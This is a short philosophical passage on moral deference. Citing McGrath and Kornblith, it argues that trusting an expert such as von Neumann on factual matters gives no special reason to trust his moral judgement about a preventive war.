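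*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation of why moral deference seems odd, which is that deferring to an equal is suspicious on any subject. Kornblith, in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, agrees with McGrath that philosophers are not the only people with moral knowledge, since people can know that rape is wrong without sophisticated reflection. If most adults are roughly equal in moral judgement, a great mathematician's moral opinion deserves about as much weight as a neighbour's. If the tendency claim is true, it may deserve slightly more, but not enough to make up for a bad argument.

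People can still sensibly accept a moral opinion from someone who knows more about the facts. McGrath gives the example of a history professor who says which Nazi was the worst. Students can believhim because he knows what each man did, without thinking him a better judge of right and wrong. Similarly, a president who asked von Neumann about attacking the Soviet Union would have had good reason to believe him about what the bombs could do, and could have compared his forecast of war with other people's. But von Neumann's skill at mathematics would have given the president no reason to trust him about whether it was right to kill millions of people to prevent a war that might never come.
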